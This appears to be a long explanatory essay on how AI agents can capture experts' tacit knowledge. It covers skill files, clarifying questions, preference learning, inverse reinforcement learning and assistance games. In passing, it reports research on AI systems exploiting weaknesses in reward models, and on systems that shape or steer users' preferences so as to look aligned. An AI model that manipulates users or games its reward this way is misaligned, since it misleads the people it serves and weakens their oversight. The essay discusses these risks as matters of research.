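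An additional instruction therefore makes the model more likely to do what it mentions, but slightly reduces the model's attention to everything else. If the model would have done the thing anyway, the instruction only reduces attention. This may be why the researchers got better results from an automatic search for requirements worth stating. The search raised accuracy by an average of 3.8% and cut the length of the prompts by 41–45%, mostly by dropping requirements that the models already met without being told.

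The search needed a checker for every requirement, including the ones it left out. A company that sends the same prompt to thousands of customers may think the checkers are worth building, but a lab with six gauges won't. The lab could get part of the benefit with less work by starting with a short request and adding only its corrections.

The compliance figures come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists. Longer prompts still increased computation in the AGENTS.md study, where developer-written context files made GPT-5.2 use 20% more reasoning tokens on the less familiar projects.

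### Skill files written by people and by models

Skill files had much better results than AGENTS.md files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 computer tasks from eight fields, each with skills that people had prepared and an automatic test of the result. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software three times per task, with and without the skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

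The benefit was largest in natural science, where success rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, though on only 14 tasks. It was much smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) and mathematics (9.7 points). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contain plenty of programming but fewer descriptions of specialised procedures such as processing scientific signals. That explanation also fits the AGENTS.md result, since those files mostly described ordinary Python projects. Skills with at most three modules did better than exhaustive ones.

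On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting, and this made the results worse. Compared with having no skills, success fell by 8.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills written by people had raised success by at least 18 points on the same combinations. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, and sometimes writing them took effort that the task needed. Some files also contained errors stated with confidence. An earlier version of the benchmark showed an average loss of only 1.3 points, according to the review *SoK* (2026). The tasks have changed since then, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions. Agents did not benefit from writing their own skills in either version, which is not very surprising, because a model that writes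 a skill from memory adds no facts it didn't already have.

Skills written by people can also do harm. In the earlier version, they lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. According to *SoK*, the worst damage occurred where the model already did well and the skill gave conflicting advice.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that SkillsBench's skills fit its tasks too well. One task, which resembles the stream lab's work, asks the agent to find flood days at US Geological Survey stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the official flood thresholds, and include code for counting the days. Li and colleagues had screened out skills that contained a particular task's answer, but these three come close to a full set of directions. Liu and colleagues therefore made conditions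 gradually less favourable on 84 of the tasks, with these results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, to load if it chose | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search through 34,000 public skills, including the task's own | 40.1% |
| The same search without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
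| No skills | 35.4% |

Two weaker models did slightly worse with general skills they had found than with no skills, perhaps because they followed advice that didn't apply. Letting the agent adapt the skills to the job recovered much of the loss, if the search had found relevant ones.

The objection matters more to some users than to others. A lab that hopes to download somebody else's expertise should expect a gain closer to 3 points than to 20. But a lab that writes a file for its own recurring job wants the file to fit that job closely, so for this purpose the favourable conditions are the realistic ones. It should also tell the agent to load the file. When the choice was left to Claude, it loaded all of a task's skills in only 49% of runs, even though they were right there. (Li and colleagues found that agents usually did open the skills in the newer version, so this may depend on the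 model and the software around it.)

### A clinician's procedure as a skill

In SkillsBench, someone had already written the expertise down. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes a case in which researchers first had to get it from an expert. Biomni, an agent built at Stanford University, uses Claude to operate hundreds of biomedical tools and databases. While working on rare diseases with the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, its developers found that Claude's default way of reaching a diagnosis differed substantially from a clinician's. They interviewed an expert, wrote down the diagnostic process step by step, and gave it to the agent as a skill.

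Anthropic calls this "previously-tacit knowledge" and reports that the agent then performed well, but doesn't give the number of cases, the accuracy before and after, or the hours of interviewing. The same article does give figures for other Biomni results. In a blind evaluation, for example, Biomni's plan for a cloning experiment matched that of a postdoctoral researcher with over five years' experience. But these results concern the agent in general, not the diagnostic skill. It is also unclear whether a second clinician would have described the same process.

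The case still shows that an interview can turn up a procedure that a capable model doesn't follow by default, and that the procedure can be written as instructions. Measuring how much of the clinician's ability the file captures would take another experiment. The simplest would test the clinician, the agent with the skill, and the agent without it on the same set of old cases whose diagnoses were later confirmed. If the agent with the skill still did worse than the clinician, the cases it missed would be a good starting point for a second interview. Like the surgeons who left out steps while teaching, the clinician probably didn't mention everything in the first interview.

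Google DeepMind claimed in July 2026 that skills make some tacit know-how portable, but even fewer measurements support this claim. Its examples are coaxing a cell line into growing and getting a simulation to run well. Natasha Latysheva, one of its computational biologists, says she has distilled parts of her research process into skills, but that agents "aren't fully reliable yet". The large gain in natural science on SkillsBench gives the claim some support for work like running simulations, but none for growing cell lines, because every SkillsBench task takes place on a computer and ends in an automatic test.

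A written brief can also record what didn't work, which papers usually omit. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) advises scientists to spend most of their time on the brief and to have the agent keep a log. The log's most important entries are failed approaches, because without a record of them the agent will try them again in its next session. Even with such a log, an agent writing cosmology software over several days made mistakes about conventions that a cosmologist would have found obvious.

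### Which question should the agent ask?

With a written file, the expert has to find the gaps, but an agent that asks questions takes over part of that work. The usual mathematical approach is to list what the person might want, assign each possibility a probability, and ask the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. Suppose the agent with the stream data is considering four possibilities.

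| What the scientist might want | Probability |
|---|---|
| Daily values, floods kept | 0.4 |
| Hourly values, floods kept | 0.3 |
| Daily values, floods removed | 0.2 |
| Hourly values, floods removed | 0.1 |

Information theory measures the uncertainty in bits, as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which here is about 1.85. The value of a question is the amount by which its answer lowers $H$ on average. If the agent asks "daily or hourly?", the scientist will say "daily" with probability 0.6, and the answer removes 0.97 bits on average. "Should I keep the floods?" has a more predictable answer, with a 0.7 chance of "yes", and removes 0.88 bits. By this measure, the agent should ask about daily or hourly values first.

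The question with the most informative answer is the wrong one to ask if a mistake on the other question would take much longer to fix. Suppose it takes five minutes to redraw the plot with hourly values but three hours to redo an analysis that treated the floods wrongly. Without asking, the agent would guess that the scientist wants daily values and the floods kept. If the guess about daily values has a 0.4 probability of being wrong, the expected loss is 2 minutes. If the guess about the floods has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, the expected loss is 54 minutes. The question about floods is therefore worth far more of the scientist's time, although its answer contains less information. She makes the same comparison when deciding whether to mention a fact unprompted, but here the agent has to estimate the probabilities and the time lost.

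The calculation also covers only the possibilities on the list. The agent has no reason to think that anyone knocked gauge 4, so nothing in the table would lead it to ask about that gauge. An open question such as "is anything wrong with any of the gauges?" might reveal the problem, but it doesn't have a fixed set of answers to put in a table.

Language models made open questions of this kind practical. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed having the model write the questions, a method they called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model interviewed people about which articles they would like to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal, and which email addresses a website should accept. It then used their answers to predict their judgments on new cases, often better than it could from instructions they wrote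 themselves or examples they labelled. Participants found that answering questions took less effort, and said that some of the questions raised points they hadn't thought of.

The last finding is the most useful here because someone writing instructions alone can't mention a point that never occurs to her. But GATE tested everyday preferences that people could explain in a few minutes. A model can draw on rough information about what people disagree on when they choose articles to generate sensible questions. It has less to draw on in a lab where the important fact is a peculiarity of one instrument.

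### Do models notice that they should ask?

A model that can ask good questions may still fail to recognize when one is needed. In the simulated conversations about snowballs, for example, the models often attempted an answer while most of the facts were missing. *What Prompts Don't Say* also cites several studies from 2025 in which models often failed to detect ambiguous requests. In one of them, Vijayvargiya and colleagues hid details from coding agents and found that the agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When the agents did interact with a simulated user, they obtained useful information and solved more tasks.

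In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems with exactly one missing fact and a list of possible questions, so the models only had to choose a question rather than write one. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. They sometimes chose wrongly on problems they could solve once given the missing fact. So a model that can do a task may still not see what is missing from it, and better scores on fully specified tasks may not bring better questions. These results are for 2025 models, however, and developers can train models to choose better questions.

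Training a model to ask more often has its own cost, which the user pays. GDPval's figures give a rough idea of how large it is. The professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for trying the model once and then redoing the work if necessary as

$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ the review, $H$ the time to do the task by hand (here not a measure of uncertainty), and $w$ the chance that the model's work is good enough. With GPT-5, they put $w$ at 39% and found that this was only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Each percentage point added to $w$ saves about 4 minutes, so a question that takes one minute to answer is worthwhile if it raises $w$ by more than a quarter of a point.

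By that standard, users should put up with quite a few questions, but this calculation leaves out some of what makes questions annoying. A person who has to stop other work to answer loses more than the minute it takes to type a reply. If the agent runs overnight and asks at midnight whether to keep the floods, it may get nothing done before morning. It could avoid some of this by asking everything it can at the start. When later doubts arise, it could state an assumption that is easy to reverse and continue. Asking twenty questions when only one matters would be harder to justify, since the scientist may start agreeing to whatever the agent suggests.

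### Questions people cannot answer

In most of these experiments, somebody had the missing information. The simulated user in the snowball problem had every fact, and the missing fact in QuestBench had a definite value. But a scientist may not know which readings the flat battery affected. If she doesn't, asking her only shows that both she and the agent are uncertain. That is still useful if the agent then flags the readings instead of choosing for her.

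If an expert has the knowledge but can't express it, the agent can ask about particular traces, as a knowledge engineer would. Prompting helped the surgeons in the airway study recall more steps, though they still missed about a third. An agent could ask many more questions than a human interviewer has time for, but answering each one would still take the expert's time.

If the agent asks about a preference she has not formed yet, such as where to put the large flood, it will treat whatever she answers as an instruction. It would be better to draw both versions and let her pick one.

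## Can preferences be inferred from choices instead of being stated?

When an agent draws two versions of a plot and a scientist picks one, she reveals something about what she wants without having to describe it. Preference learning means estimating what people want from their choices, ratings, corrections and ordinary behaviour. It seems well suited to tacit knowledge, because someone who can say only that a peak looks "too square" may still pick the right trace every time. But the system observes only which option she picked, so to predict what she would want in another case, it has to assume how her choices relate to her preferences. If that assumption is wrong, its predictions can be badly wrong too.

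### From picks to a reward

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each output has a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(A) - r(B))\big)}$$

This is the earlier formula for choices with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. If the scores are equal, she picks each output half the time. A gap of 1 means she picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from her choices. If she prefers A 73% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. Only gaps matter, since adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also predicts choices between outputs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps add up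 to 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Others had tried the same basic approach on much simpler tasks. The paper made it work with large neural networks and is the main origin of what developers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

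The robot tries things out, and the software shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these answers. If it gave probability $P$ to the clip the person chose, its error is $-\ln P$. For example, if it gave the left clip a probability of 0.73, the error is 0.31 if the person picks the left clip and 1.31 if they pick the right. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce the total error. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to raise its predicted score, which produces new clips to compare. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons during training helped, because it stopped the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

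The method needed little human labour. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, answered most comparisons in three to five seconds, and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The people judging the clips did not need to know how to do a backflip or explain what makes a good one.

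People make mistakes when they compare clips, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that they answer at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, even when the gap in scores is huge, people choose the higher-scoring clip only 95% of the time. It is less clear how people judge a clip. The standard model assumes that they add up the reward within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) argues that this is flawed and proposes a model based on regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. For example, someone might prefer a runner who starts far back and runs well to one who starts near the finish and dawdles.

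AI laboratories now apply the procedure to pairs of answers from language models, and combine it with rubrics and rewards for passing automatic checks. Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model to make the answers people chose more likely relative to the ones they rejected. *SP3O* (2026) uses people's preferences to estimate how much more valuable one stretch of behaviour is than another, and updates the agent directly from these estimates. These methods still assume that a reward function can describe people's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out about direct preference optimisation in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

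### Many reasons for the same behaviour

A lab may have few comparisons but years of logs of what its scientists did. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from such behaviour, usually by assuming that people do what is best for them, with some random error.

If the scientist deletes a reading of six metres, she may think the sensor failed, or she may be studying droughts and have no use for floods. A system that watches her for longer could probably tell which, because she would delete a flood that three other gauges confirm only if she were studying droughts.

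Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which represents how she acts on it, including all her mistakes. Her behaviour is $p(R)$. Even a system that knows what she would do in every possible situation knows only $p(R)$, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same result. Several such pairs fit the scientist who deletes suspicious readings.

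| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Data without sensor errors | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Data with as many sensor errors as possible | By reversing every sensible judgement |
| To do exactly what she does | By taking whatever action satisfies her most at that moment |
| Nothing | By acting this way whatever she wants |

The second row is an example of the paper's best-known argument, that a perfectly rational agent with reward $R$ behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward $-R$. In the paper's notation, $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so $-p(-R) = p(R)$.

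Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't rule out the odd rows. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the first row into a program for the second, so the two are almost equally simple. The last two rows may even be simpler than the first, since they need little more than a description of what the scientist does. A realistic account of her also has to include how large each of her biases is. It would have to cover facts like those from one experiment, in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

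The argument about minus signs is hard to reject because it depends only on using a programming language in which reversing a planner and a reward takes little code. The claim that the realistic explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person over time.

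The result also applies to stated preferences. Typing "keep the floods" is behaviour, and an anti-rational scientist would type it if she wanted the floods deleted. The result is therefore no reason to prefer instructions to choices, since both need some assumption that people mostly act and speak in line with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and note that people must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. With even a rough assumption of this kind, a system can immediately rule out the second row.

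### What unlimited data could settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what remains uncertain about people's preferences even if the system has unlimited data and the right model of how people choose. This is a question of identifiability, or whether the data could single out one answer.

They show that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more about her preferences than one who never does. Suppose the scientist prefers result A to B and B to C. If she is perfectly consistent, her choices show only that order. The agent may have to choose between a method that always gives B and one that gives A or C with equal probability, and the order alone doesn't show which is better. Her errors can, because she makes more of them when two results are close in value. With the score of C set to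 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives the following.

| How often she picks the better result | Score of B | Score of A | Average of A and C | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B 73%, B over C 95% | 3 | 4 | 2 | Always B |
| A over B 95%, B over C 73% | 1 | 4 | 2 | A or C |

This works only if her errors become rarer as the gap grows, exactly as the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error would not reveal how large the gaps are.

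If the setting doesn't change, the remaining ambiguity is usually harmless. With most kinds of data they consider, behaviour that is best under any reward function that fits the data is also best under the true one. The exception is error-free comparisons, for the reason above.

Inferred preferences can be much less reliable in a new setting. Suppose that restarting a data logger gives a complete record half the time and a gap the other half. A system that watches when the scientist restarts it can learn only the average value of restarting. That average is 5 if a complete record is worth 10 and a gap is worth 0, but it is also 5 if the values are swapped, so the scientist would behave the same way in both cases. If the lab then buys a logger that always gives a complete record after a restart, restarting is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more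 generally that demonstrations from one environment may give no information about the value of any action whose consequences are different in another.

The proof allows a reward to depend on an action's outcome, and people's preferences often do. But the ambiguity in the logger example is easy to remove by showing the scientist a complete record and a gap and asking which she prefers. In Skalse and colleagues' model, unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with errors of the right kind, determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, but they may not determine it for things that were impossible there. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining suitable kinds of data reduces the ambiguity, and they suggest collecting data from several environments. A lab that plans to use an agent on a new river therefore has a good reason to include examples from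 more than one river.

### Can ordinary assumptions fill the gap?

A natural reply is that inferring preferences can start from what we already know about people. They are roughly rational and their biases are fairly well known, so an approximately correct model of them should give approximately correct preferences.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the last step can fail. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are nearly unrelated. One assumption they examine is the discount factor, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step of delay. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard methods cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true if the assumption about how actions lead to outcomes is slightly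 wrong.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can have a large effect. For example, a reward function might give 1,000 points for entering a state and take them away on leaving, adjusted for the delay. Under the assumed discount factor these points cancel out, so the algorithm can't determine whether they are part of what the person wants. If the true factor is 0.01 higher, about 10 points are left over for every step spent in that state, which outweighs ordinary rewards of around 1 point a step.

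This is a worst case, and a practical algorithm would probably avoid a reward function with such large offsetting rewards and penalties. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their standard of error is strict and that they mostly consider unlimited data and three simple models of choice. They also mention a 2021 empirical study in which wrong models of people led to large errors about their preferences, but better models reduced the errors. So the theorem shows that an approximately correct model doesn't guarantee accurate inferences about preferences, but improving the model can still help.

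One way to improve it is to list people's known biases, but the list may leave out important ones. Another is to learn the biases from data, which Skalse and Abate say has met significant practical difficulties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. A decision the scientist made in two seconds at the end of the day would then count for less than one she thought about for an hour. They suggest this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an anti-rational person doesn't fit the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

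Language models make possible a different kind of response to the theorem, because their training text contains many examples of people explaining what they want, why they did something and what they regret. A model that has learned to imitate this text has picked up many of the assumptions people make about one another. This doesn't refute the theorem, since developers still have to assume that people mostly write about their wishes sincerely. But that assumption is safe, and a current model won't conclude that a hydrologist who deletes sensor errors wants to keep them.

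This reply helps much less when several explanations are reasonable. A language model can suggest that the scientist deleted a reading because the sensor failed, because she studies droughts, or because a reviewer once complained about outliers. All three reasons are common among scientists, so general knowledge of people won't identify the right one. The system needs evidence about her in particular, or it could ask her.

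### Averaging people who want different things

The formulas so far describe one person's preferences, but developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine the effects of hidden context, their term for differences between people that the data don't record.

Their example is an assistant that advises high-school students on college admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, or use the space for something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value the other material at 1 point and the grant information at 0. The remaining 20% value the grant information at 10 points and the other material at 0. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 2 points per user and the other material 0.8. But 80% of users will choose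 the other material, so the Bradley-Terry model scores that material higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. The assistant therefore learns to leave out the grant, and more comparisons from the same users would only make it more confident in that choice.

A majority preference at least suits the majority, but with more options, the winner may be nobody's favourite. Suppose half of a hydrology department studies floods and half studies droughts, and an agent offers them four displays of the same data.

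| Display | Rank for flood researchers | Rank for drought researchers | Average share who prefer it to another display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot scaled for floods | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Plot scaled for droughts | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Plot that shows everything poorly | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Table | 3 | 3 | 33% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over the options, the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the last column. Election theorists call this rule a Borda count. The agent would therefore give everyone the plot that shows everything poorly, although each researcher would much prefer one of the others. Recording whether each researcher studies floods or droughts would be enough to remove the problem.

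Pooling different people's comparisons isn't always harmful. If people differ only by random noise that affects all the options alike, the fitted scores rank the options by their average value to people. When the differences are systematic, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average, because a comparison doesn't record how much anyone cares. Giving more weight to people who care more would be risky, since people with extreme views may want something dangerous. People who know how their answers are counted also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

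As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting people's judgements. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Using the low end of the range as the score reduced this to 13.4% for one version of the method and 20.3% for another. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2% or 66.4%, depending on the version.

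The method would show that the hydrologists disagree about the flood plot, but not which of them want it. Choosing the low end of each range would also tend to favour displays that nobody strongly dislikes, such as the one that shows everything poorly. That caution makes sense for preventing harmful answers, but it would not help with personal taste.

### How many choices from each person?

Some preferences take only a few choices to learn. Suppose earlier data show that an agent's users study either floods or droughts, and that they pick the display made for their field 88% of the time. Two matching picks then identify a person's field with 98% confidence. Two are enough mainly because the earlier data had already established that there were two groups and what each of them wanted.

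Learning without such groups takes far more effort. Suppose the scientist prefers the later of two duplicate readings, but only by a gap of 1, so that she picks the better plot 73% of the time. The agent would need about 19 comparisons that differ only in this respect to distinguish her preference from chance with reasonable confidence. Learning 20 separate conventions would take 380 comparisons, or more than six hours at a minute each, while writing them down might take half an hour. Choosing takes less effort than writing only if she can't say what she wants, or if each choice gives information about many conventions at once.

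One design makes better use of each choice by learning separate rewards for a few general qualities, such as brevity, caution or level of detail, and then adjusting only their weights for each situation or person. The scientist then needs to reveal only a few weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a version that adjusts the weights by context and consider it adequate for systems with a limited job. The design fails for preferences that don't reduce to the chosen qualities, and the agent can't learn from a weight on caution that somebody knocked gauge 4. The weights may also fail to carry over between tasks, since someone who wants short emails may still want detailed figure captions. People who compare answers usually judge how well each does one particular job, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward model built from such judgements will generalise far beyond that job.

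Asking people directly may be more efficient, since GATE's short interviews often predicted people's judgements better than examples they had labelled. This suggests that any personalised reward model should have to beat the same language model given a short written note about the person, as well as a model that knows nothing about them. If the note does as well, it has the advantage that the lab can read it, correct it and keep it when changing models, none of which is easy with learned weights.

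### What if the preference doesn't exist yet?

All these methods treat a preference as something the person already has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often construct preferences from values and reasons when they need them. On their account, a person first judges the options by each value separately, then decides how to trade the values off in this situation, and then chooses. When the scientist compares two drafts of her figure, she can see that the inset makes the low flows readable and that the large flood has more impact in the main plot. She then decides how much each matters for this paper. A record of her choice leaves out this reasoning. The same values could lead her to the opposite choice in her next paper, and a system that had learned only "she likes insets" would then predict the wrong one.

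Sometimes a person may neither prefer one option nor think the two equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at the risk of severe poverty, and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. The 2017 procedure let people mark two clips as not comparable, but left those pairs out of the dataset. The reward model was therefore not trained on these judgments, and still gave the clips scores.

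Interacting with the system can also change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system aligned with a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It adds that satisfying expressed preferences is a poor test, because a system could pass by shaping those preferences. If the agent always draws the inset version first and draws it better, the scientist may start to prefer insets, and her choices will then seem to show that the agent understood her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a related risk that a system earning different rewards in different contexts has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

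They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected by it could agree on. For an agent that cleans data, these might include preserving the original file and reporting every excluded reading. The scientist would want this on reflection, even if she tends to click on the tidier-looking version.

This is a good argument against using her clicks to decide everything, but it doesn't make preference learning unnecessary. A standard for good data cleaning won't specify whether she wants daily or hourly values. Somebody also has to write the standards, which will have gaps like any other specification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward is reasonable for narrow tasks in which people readily trade off their values, such as planning a trip. Making a monthly plot of water levels seems to be such a task.

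Comparisons also work better than instructions when the scientist's preferences are unformed, because she chooses with both drafts in front of her. Problems arise if the system treats her choice as a lasting preference. It could reduce them by recording her reason if she gives one, varying which draft it shows first, and checking again when the kind of paper changes. These precautions take a little more of her time but don't require a different theory of what she wants.

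### Staying uncertain about what the person wants

Ordinary RLHF estimates the reward and then trains the system to maximise that estimate as though it were correct. In an assistance game, the system keeps track of its uncertainty about the reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines this as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment to maximise a shared reward. The person knows the reward, while the assistant starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of such a game, in which the person can only state preferences between clips.

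Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the scientist wants certain rows gone. Deleting them permanently is worth 1 point if it is right and costs 20 if it is wrong. If the agent acted on its best guess as though it were certain, it would expect to gain a point by deleting them. If it takes its doubt into account, it expects to lose, since

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$$

The agent would do better to mark the rows and continue working. If the scientist later copies values from the marked rows, the agent can infer that she is less likely to want them deleted. It doesn't need a special rule against irreversible actions, because its caution follows from its uncertainty and the size of the possible loss.

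The main practical difficulty is the number of things a person might want. *AssistanceZero* attempts to scale the approach to a building task in a world like the video game Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. If all of them were equally likely, it would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. No program can consider so many goals one by one, so the method uses techniques developed for playing complex games and predicting human behaviour. The task is still easier than a laboratory setting in one respect, because the designers choose the distribution of goals in advance and the true goal is therefore always among the possibilities.

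Nobody can write such a distribution for the stream lab, so the agent may never consider a damaged gauge, just as when it chooses questions from a list. The agent also needs a model of how the scientist's actions reflect her goals, and an error in that model can mislead it in the ways Skalse and Abate describe. The game also assumes she knows the reward from the start. If she is still making up her mind about the inset, the agent is right to be uncertain, but it can't learn her answer by watching her because she hasn't settled on one.

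## Can a model learn what experts never wrote down?

A system that watches a scientist work can try to learn how she does it, as well as what she wants. Suppose it sees a few thousand stream traces that she has sorted into loose cables and storms. It may learn to sort new traces about as well as she does, even though she has never explained her judgment beyond saying "too square". This is possible only because the lab kept her verdicts. If it had deleted the bad readings and published only the clean series, a model trained on that series would never see a trace from a loose cable. Much of the disagreement about models and tacit knowledge is over how much expert work leaves a record that a model could learn from.

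### Getting round Polanyi's paradox

Conventional software does only what a programmer has spelled out, but people do many things easily that they can't spell out. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. It helps explain why computers took over bookkeeping and data entry long before they could write a tactful email. Machine learning offers a way around it, because a system can learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, give the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A language model will probably make it professional and conciliatory, although no programmer has defined "conciliatory" or said when that tone is appropriate. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues take this as a sign that models can acquire tacit knowledge from their training examples.

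The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described the same shift at a workshop, according to the National Academies' *Hurdles for AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024). AI had been moving from tasks whose rules people can state, such as chess, to tasks whose rules they can't, such as vision. He thought models were useful in science for producing many ideas, but experts would have to sort them because nothing guaranteed that the ideas were sound.

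In *I don't think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy Lee describes a small test in which a model showed a skill it could not put into words. Lee gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about a Canadian maple syrup theft. The model was unsure who wrote them and suggested two other writers. When he added four more paragraphs, it confidently named him. When asked why, it could not point to any phrase, argument or structure that identified him. Lee says two other journalists have recently confirmed that models can identify writers from their prose.

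Nobody wrote rules for recognising Lee's prose, so the model must have learned to do it from examples. Those examples were ideal, because Lee has published for more than 20 years and a prose style is fully present in the text. An explanation may also be possible even though the model couldn't give one. A statistician might find that Lee uses certain common words unusually often, much as the psychologists in Polanyi's shock experiments could name the syllables that their subjects could not.

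### What did the customer-support tool pass on?

Most of the evidence that such learning matters at work comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main study. They followed 5,172 people, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. The company introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, so the system is about two years older than ChatGPT and far weaker than current models. Its supplier had trained it further on past chats, labelled with how each chat turned out and whether the company considered the worker a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies, which workers could edit or ignore, and linked to the company's technical documents.

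People received the assistant at different times, partly because the supplier could run only a few training sessions a week. The researchers could therefore compare the change in each worker's results with the change among colleagues who did not yet have it. They used the equation

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that worker $i$ resolved per hour in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for lasting differences between workers, $\delta_t$ for anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and $X_{it}$ for the worker's time in the job. $AI_{it}$ is 1 when the worker has the assistant and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ estimates the assistant's effect, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained.

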